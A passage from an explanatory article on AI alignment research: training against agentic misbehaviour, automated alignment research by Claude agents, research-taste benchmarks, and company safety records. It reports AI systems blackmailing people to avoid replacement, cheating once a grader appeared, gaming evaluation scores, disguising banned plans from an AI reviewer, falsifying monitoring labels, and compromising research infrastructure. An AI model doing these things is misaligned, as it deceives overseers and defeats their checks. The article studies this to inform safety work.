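The researchers then trained the model on examples in which a user described an ethical dilemma and the AI, facing no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. This cut misbehaviour to about 1 percent, using one twenty-eighth as much text as near-copies of the test had needed for the same result. It also improved the model's performance on a broader set of automated tests, which training on near-copies had hardly changed. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

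*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out those principles. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none written with blackmail in mind, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. But that reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless, so it was a less demanding test than training that rewards cheating.

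Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of written principles. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a love of America. The first copy's answers then favored cheaper art and transport, and the second's favored more pro-American political positions.

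The cheese experiment shows that good behaviour in training can fit several different goals, and that the examples alone don't settle which one a model learns. Developers can influence this by first explaining the reason for the behaviour. Li and colleagues found similar gains in tests where an agent could harm people to avoid being replaced. Training on documents explaining the principles, and then on examples, cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left it at 48 and 14 percent. With enough examples, the second model did about as well without the documents, so their main advantage for that model may be that it needs fewer examples.

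Training a model on documents doesn't always work as intended, though. Jose and Stastny gave their Llama model about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find bugs. The model adopted this view, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Documents that linked cheating to some new ethical opinion did steer the model as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add an association but does not easily override one the model already has, in this case between cheating and being bad.

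Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Good principles therefore seem to carry over well when later training supports them or is neutral, but there is little reason yet to rely on them when it conflicts with them.

### Newer models against older ones

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, with the blackmail rate falling from 96 percent to zero. Some of this improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the test, and models with more recent training data may have read about this well-known test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models. That comparison is more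 convincing evidence for the improved training methods, which Anthropic used on every model from Opus 4.5 onwards.

Vaid's result for Claude Opus 5.5 is useful because it comes from outside Anthropic, but it includes no older Claude model for comparison. In July 2026, however, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. Newer models do seem to behave better on the problems their developers have worked on.

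The improvement came after people changed the training, and these results don't suggest that intelligence caused it. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and so hadn't prepared the model to act on its own. Claude Opus 4, the more capable of the two models they compared, was more prone to such behaviour than Sonnet 4.

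### The dispute over what the results mean

Evan Hubinger, who helped create Hacker-Opus, agrees that current models are quite well aligned, but he argued in "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem" that the difficult parts lie ahead. Garriga-Alonso, who expects current methods to be enough, replied in the comments, and the experiments leave room for both views.

They first disagreed about bad characters. Garriga-Alonso argued that these come from human writing, which contains no real superintelligences, so a misaligned model will act recognisably like a human villain. Hubinger thought that training a model to be extremely capable would also change which characters it draws on. Today's over-the-top examples worried him because they suggest that researchers haven't yet seen what a capable misaligned character looks like. The cartoonish answers about bank robbery fit Garriga-Alonso's description,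 while Hacker-Opus, which looked fine until a grader appeared, is closer to what Hubinger had in mind.

On reinforcement learning, Garriga-Alonso expected models to accept correction if their principles call for it, because they reason like people and not like utility maximisers. Hubinger replied that some tasks directly reward gaining resources and power, so any model that scores well on them must pursue both, however decent it was at the start. The Hacker-Opus results partly support Hubinger. Enough reward for cheating overcame the model's earlier restraint, but didn't make it want power for its own sake.

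They disagreed most deeply about supervision. Garriga-Alonso trusted a process in which each model helps align the next. Hubinger granted that this might work but said the gap between successive models is growing because progress is exponential. Another participant objected that this depends on the units, since progress looks linear on scales based on how often one model beats another. Hubinger also feared that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and pass its own goals on to its successor without having to seize power itself.

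Optimism has grown nonetheless. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models more aligned than he expected.

None of these experiments tests a system stronger than its overseers. Vaid knew which test was faulty, so a pass proved that an agent had cheated. Wang's graders could tell that robbing a bank was bad advice, and Anthropic's researchers could read the blackmail emails. Garriga-Alonso pointed to "sandwiching" experiments, in which people with little expertise use AI help to supervise a model that knows more than they do. These come closest to testing such a system, and the results impressed him. But they work as experiments only because someone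 more expert can check the answers afterwards.

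## Experiments in which AI systems do alignment research

In a sandwiching experiment, people supervise a model that knows more than they do. In a cheaper version, a small AI model replaces the people and supervises a larger model. Researchers can score the results numerically. In 2026 Anthropic gave this problem to a team of AI agents, which did far better than two of the company's researchers. A larger study in August had a similar result. Both are good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research when somebody can score the results, but the comparisons with people are less fair than they appear from the headline numbers.

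### Weak-to-strong supervision

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong supervision in 2023. A weak model (the teacher) labels a set of examples, for instance by picking the better of two replies, and researchers train a strong model (the student) on those labels. They also train another copy of the strong model on the correct labels, to find out how well the student could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's gain over the teacher's score, as a fraction of the other copy's gain. A student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0, and one that scores lower than its teacher has a negative PGR.

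A strong student model can outperform its only teacher because it has already learned a great deal, so the teacher's labels mainly have to show it which task to do. Suppose the teacher gets 30 of 100 labels wrong. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them, and the student does best by learning to give correct answers. But if the teacher makes its mistakes by always choosing the longer reply, "choose the longer reply" fits every label, and a capable student may learn that rule instead. Human supervisors make both kinds of mistake, so a good training method has to get the student to use what it has already learned without also learning its teacher's systematic mistakes.

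### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. The teacher and the student were small open Qwen models with half a billion and four billion parameters, respectively. They had to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

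Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. The copies thought up methods, ran the experiments, and sent their student's answers to a server that returned a PGR. They could do this as often as they liked.

The researchers gave each copy a different but vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each example gets. Without these directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their final PGR was almost three times the human PGR, well short of 0.97. A fixed workflow also made the results worse, because it stopped the copies from running tests that needed few resources before ones that needed more.

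One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each of the teacher's labels as an unreliable clue. Suppose the student's own guess gives reply A a 20 percent chance of being the better one. The teacher picks A, and on comparisons like this the teacher is right 60 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27.

The method therefore trains the student towards reply B, against its teacher's advice.

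Wen and colleagues tried this method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The model improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. They attribute this to the student's guesses, which were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, a student that starts at 50 percent ends at 60 percent for reply A, so the teacher's label stays the same and the method adds almost nothing. They had asked the model only for a one-letter answer and think letting it reason first might have worked better.

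The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports this trial as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method tested the most effective one. The full report doesn't support that, since it lists another method with a PGR of 0.93. The trial is evidence that a good result on small models may not carry over to a large one, but nobody has reported trying the best method on a large model.

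The researchers also tried two of the methods on checking maths answers and code for correctness, tasks that Claude hadn't worked on. They let themselves adjust the settings but not the methods.

| | Chat replies | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method tuned by people | 0.23 | – | about half of 0.47 |
| Claude's best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Claude's next best method | – | 0.75 | below 0 |

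The results on maths and code are more informative than the PGR of 0.97. The server computed each PGR from the correct answers, so Claude learned a little about those answers from every submission and could fit its methods to that particular test over hundreds of hours. People supervising a superhuman AI would have no such server, because nobody would know the correct answers. They could use a method that has already been found and that works on a new task without further scoring. A PGR of 0.94 on maths is a very good sign of that, and 0.47 on code is a fairly good one, though both tasks still used the same two small models.

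### How the agents gamed the score

The copies of Claude also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest, or worked out some of the correct labels from changes in the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

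Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

People could catch this cheating because the problem was small and they understood it well. They also found Claude's honest methods easy to follow, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports the claim that checking is easier than inventing, at least for experimental work with a clear score. It provides little evidence about errors that reviewers don't recognise, which are the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

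### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision models a future problem, but in August Anthropic had its agents work on faults that AI systems already have. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers ten, including deception, flattery, power seeking, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read the literature, chose a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour before sending it for scoring. They weren't allowed to train it on answers from a stronger model, so they couldn't copy Claude's own good behaviour into it.

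Each fault had three to five tests. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the new method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test results, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is only 40. If it closes none of the gap on even one test, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore had to reduce the fault in general, because a high score on one test couldn't make up for failing another.

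Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw. The improvements persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always showed up when an AI auditor invented new situations to provoke the fault. In a separate run where the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over, so using a variety of tests probably mattered.

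The methods may have made the model less capable. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's general ability, but their samples were so small that this check would miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some of these drops may be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop in all ten. Before adopting such a method, a company would want to know how much usefulness it was trading for safety.

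### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic also paid 28 people to compete with the agents. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper about one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and supplied 30 ideas in total for seven of the ten faults. Anthropic's researchers then carried out each idea faithfully. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

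The researchers acknowledge that the contest favored the agents. People had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try a method, look at the score and improve it. The scoring rule added to this advantage, because an idea that helped on four tests and narrowly failed on the fifth scored zero, and only an agent could see the zero and fix the problem. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

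The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. Suppose that every method has a true score of 50 and that random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 150 methods would then score about 63 and the best of four human ideas about 55, so luck alone would put the agents 8 points ahead. Luck can't explain why the agents' methods also worked on new tests, so the methods are useful, but the agents' lead over people is probably smaller than it looks.

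The most striking comparison in Anthropic's summary is for deception, where Claude's best method closed 85 percent of the gap and six human ideas closed an average of 20 percent. When Anthropic compares Claude's best method with the best human idea, Claude's is only 20 percent ahead.

Those two ideas for deception are also much alike. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly, and both include cases where the pressure favours the truth, so that the model doesn't learn to contradict everyone. They differ mainly in details, which an agent can improve by trying 150 versions. The agents generally stayed close to published work. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods used one known technique, training the model on its own unflattering answers.

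A further test does suggest that the agents didn't need people's ideas. Thirty runs that started from the human proposals did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This test is fairer than the contest because both sets of runs had the same chance to iterate. However, every run still depended on people to choose the faults and build the tests.

Cheating was rarer than in April. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent, and the researchers excluded them. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it wrote training data that imitated a test, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted. The true rate could be higher,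 since the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and relied partly on agents writing down their intentions. Anthropic warns that future models may not write theirs down.

### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

The plan for automated alignment relies on each AI helping to align a more capable successor. In the main August experiments, the agents were much more capable than the models they trained, so the researchers also ran a small trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8.

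In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit of all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. Getting so close with so little data suggests that much of the work of fixing known faults now takes few resources.

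The result is weaker evidence about the plan as a whole. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, so this was a very small step up in capability. The early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 chose its winner by the same kind of audit that produced the final score, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems outside the ten. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, which is what made Hacker-Opus misbehave. They also knew which faults to look for, and a successor with a fault nobody had thought of could have done just as well on this audit.

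### How AI compares with experts at capability research

Whether these results help alignment catch up depends on what AI can do for capability research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI and people on more even terms, using eight research tasks such as choosing training data and training language models. Most of this is capability research, but the tasks also include making models resist adversarial prompts.

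To measure skill at choosing experiments and interpreting results separately from programming skill, the researchers had the same AI agent write the code in every attempt, while a person or an AI model decided what to try. Everyone had 40 hours of computing on one chip and up to 120 hours to use it. The 24 human experts had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and at least two attempted each task. Like the models, they could learn from each experiment before designing the next.

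The main measure is how much computing experts and models need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

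These conditions were fairer to people than those in either of Anthropic's studies:

| | Could people learn from their results? | Human score | AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, for seven days | Best of four tuned methods | Best found by nine agents in 800 hours |
| *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* | No | Best of about four ideas per fault | Best of about 150 methods per fault |
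| Jaffe and Sherburn | Yes, with the same computing budget as the AI | Best of two or more attempts per task | Average of six attempts per task |

In Anthropic's studies, picking the best result favoured the AI. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt with the model's average, which favours people, and Opus 5.5 still did better. Their result is therefore the most convincing of the three as a comparison with experts.

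They also found that the best models' speed multiplier for reaching a given result had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result had doubled only about every 15 months. None of the 540 final submissions they classified used a method with a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have called for one. The models were weak at checking whether an improvement was due to chance, which matters for science. The best experts first measured how much a result varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

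These numbers suggest that AI is good at both alignment and capability problems when it gets a quick and reliable score. This fits Cotton-Barratt's expectation that the two kinds of automation will arrive at about the same time. We can't tell from the numbers which kind of research AI speeds up more, because no study has yet given the same people and the same models both kinds of problems.

The August study predicts that alignment will have the harder time later on. Its agents could test a method in about half an hour of training, but some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took two days, five agents would complete five trials in 48 hours, instead of the current 150 or so. Thinking faster wouldn't help them much, because they would spend most of the time waiting.

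### Research tasks without a score

In all these experiments, someone had already decided what counted as success. Several groups have also tried to measure how well AI handles fuzzy tasks, which have no agreed standard for success.

Jaffe and Sherburn took the simplest approach and hid the score on four of their tasks. They told the models that someone would grade the result, but not how. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The experts could still see the score, so the figures understate how the models would compare with people working without it. Opus 5.0 built its own test from public data that resembled what it thought the graders would use. Alignment researchers also have to build their own tests, but here a correct test existed and the model only had to guess it.

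How well AI systems choose which experiments to run is harder to assess. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six leading models seven new papers on language processing and had them propose experiments, predict the results and rank their own proposals. Other AI agents then ran nearly all of the 415 experiments. A panel of AI models judged 194 of them to be sound, valuable and new, which is a high rate. But the study didn't clearly show that the models could tell which of their ideas were best. Their first choice matched the panel's favourite more often than a random pick did, but not clearly more often than the experiment they had written down first. Because the judges were also AI models, they may share the proposers' blind spots.

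*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The agents often picked the same topics as people but rarely the same concrete approaches, and on ideas they reached only 18 percent of the level at which human papers match one another. Because an unusual proposal might be better than what people did, experts also reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, and those that matched no human paper did worst. The models tested included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models may do considerably better.

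*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the test closest to alignment. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals for safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and models were then asked which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, and nearly all the other models did no better than chance. The researchers agreed with one another about 77 percent of the time.

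Even the 60 percent score could be due to chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score about that well roughly once in 40 tries, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all of them had been guessing independently, the chance of at least one such score would be more than one in three. But Fable 5 improved from 48 percent to 60 percent when it had more time to think, which suggests that it has some real skill.

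Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. A better prompt or a little training might fix this, so the gap between AI and people may be easier to close than the overall score implies.

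Baig and colleagues found that before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had talked in pairs and the team had kept only the judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77 percent once the team had also dropped the close calls. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model that matched these experts perfectly could still share their mistakes.

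In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests training models on examples of good research taste. Collecting those examples looks laborious, since Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers, several rounds of scoring and hours of discussion to get 92 pairs that they trusted.

AI does better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models reason about questions that no experiment can settle, such as those in philosophy and in forecasting the risks of AI. Most of the index depends on how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments match those of experts, and the rest on the consistency of the model's beliefs and its grasp of decision theory. Random guessing scores zero, and the researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6, and the leading models' scores have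 risen steadily since late 2024.

This is the best evidence so far that AI's conceptual reasoning is improving along with its other abilities. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated almost all of the arguments, so the index largely measures agreement with Cooper. Other experts who rated some of the arguments mostly agreed with Cooper. Opus 5 also did no better than chance at choosing between safety proposals. Either that test is too small to detect its skill, or a model that can spot bad arguments isn't necessarily good at recognising promising projects.

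Anthropic suggests, as Leike does, that having many ideas might make up for poor research taste. That worked in Anthropic's own experiments because it could use a score to pick out the good ideas afterwards, but nobody has such a score for judging whether a new model is safe.

The August study proposes a way to score at least part of this judgement. Researchers would give an AI everything known about one generation of models and have it predict which new faults would appear in the next. Developers could try this on past generations, where they already know what went wrong. An AI that reliably predicted those faults would have shown some of the foresight that alignment researchers need. The test could only count faults that somebody eventually noticed.

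## What the AI companies' own records show

AI agents can do some alignment research quickly, but that helps only if companies assign them to it. The best guide to what companies will do is what they have done so far. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody can rerun a company's history with a different budget or without its rivals, and because most of the numbers come from the companies themselves. The companies benefit from looking capable to investors and careful to governments and customers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a $1 trillion public company, so a 1 percent change in its share price changes its value by $10 billion.

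### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Their deadline for solving superintelligence alignment was mid-2027. Leike called the commitment the largest investment anyone had made in alignment.

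The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company added more. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, the team's 20 units would go from 20 percent of the total in 2023 to 2.5 percent in 2026.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources also said nobody had settled how to count the 20 percent, for example whether the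 team should get an equal amount each year.

Leike had a reason to justify leaving, and he joined Anthropic, a rival, later that month. Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have had grievances. But their accounts agree with his, and OpenAI could have refuted them by publishing what the team had received, but didn't at the time.

It is harder to say why the promise failed. One explanation is competition for chips inside a fast-growing company. Another is that Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, lost his influence after he voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and Altman returned within a week. In either case, the public promise did not protect the team, as it had no schedule, no outside auditor and no agreed way to measure whether it was being kept.

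OpenAI kept the plan for an automated researcher after the team ended. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants this system to advance both "deep learning and alignment", and says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It did not commit any particular share of the system's time to alignment.

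### How much AI speeds up research inside the companies

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, whereas before June they had done less work than people. These figures measure effort, so they include the time agents spend on tasks they fail.

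In November, OpenAI estimated in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), that its agents had completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour human tasks without any help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

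If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast, or 1/(1 − 0.46). In practice, people also have to set the tasks and check the results. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

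OpenAI sells these agents, so it has an interest in showing that they work. But it volunteered some unflattering numbers and warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its measures of activity rose.

Anthropic let staff from METR work at the company for eleven weeks, and METR published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica points out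 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, and it shows how competition limits what the public can learn about safety.

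Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. His argument uses a simple model of progress in AI software:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In this model, a company with a fixed amount of computing power needs about 3.5 times as much labour to make progress twice as fast. If it also doubles its computing power, it needs only twice the labour. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation for the acceleration, but the computing power used for experiments is separate. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that if it did, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below half.

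If he is right, the speed-up depends heavily on which chips a company buys and who gets to use them. Faster researchers can't make alignment catch up if they have too few chips for their experiments.

### The share that goes to safety

Nearly all these figures combine safety and capability research, but Anthropic has published one that separates them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

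The figure covers a single week, and the company decided what counted as safety. It probably also understates the effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training leading models does, as Anthropic pointed out in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). We can't compare the 6 percent directly with OpenAI's old promise of 20 percent, because that was a share of a fixed stock and this is a share of current research spending. Still, a company founded over concerns about safety has an obvious reason to want this number to look high, so it is unlikely to have understated it deliberately.

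Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee it. According to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It wasn't doing any of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude rated how automated each task was, and a separate copy of Claude made the final judgement, so these percentages could be biased in ways nobody has measured.

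Anthropic's staff are running short of time to check what its AI agents do. In August the company's monitoring system blocked about one in every 47,000 actions by AI agents. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority went to a person. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic therefore already relies on AI for much of its day-to-day safety work, though monitoring known kinds of misbehaviour is much easier than the conceptual research that Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt worry about.

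### Models that companies held back

AI companies have sometimes delayed capability work for safety reasons. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release.

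On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it limited work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. But the chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. It follows that the other models had been using about three times as many chips as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

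The restriction moved a worrying model into safer surroundings, as intended, but it hardly slowed OpenAI's research as a whole. OpenAI drew the same lesson, writing that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". Whether a safety measure gives alignment researchers more time therefore depends partly on what the company does with the chips the measure frees.

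Anthropic went further in November by delaying a model it hadn't trained yet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

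At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause protects the public from misuse but doesn't slow research, because Anthropic can keep using unreleased models internally.

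Anthropic has also committed to a waiting period, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for alignment research. This is a small version of what the bootstrapping plan requires, a period in which a company's best AI works on safety and not on its successor.

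These measures will come into force at the right time only if companies recognise danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much time the delays buy

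In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the model's estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use methods improved by six more weeks of work.

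The 14-day wait makes more difference if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimates of the effects of this wait and the longer one that Amodei wants governments to require.

| Measure | Estimate by | What it postpones | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
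| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

If superintelligence were six generations of models away, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, but Gould and Bostock estimate a total delay of less than half that. The total is smaller because researchers carry on with the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

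These estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up. The Project also wants governments to pause AI research, so it has some reason to find voluntary measures inadequate. But the main point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, and by either estimate his measures would add much less than a year.

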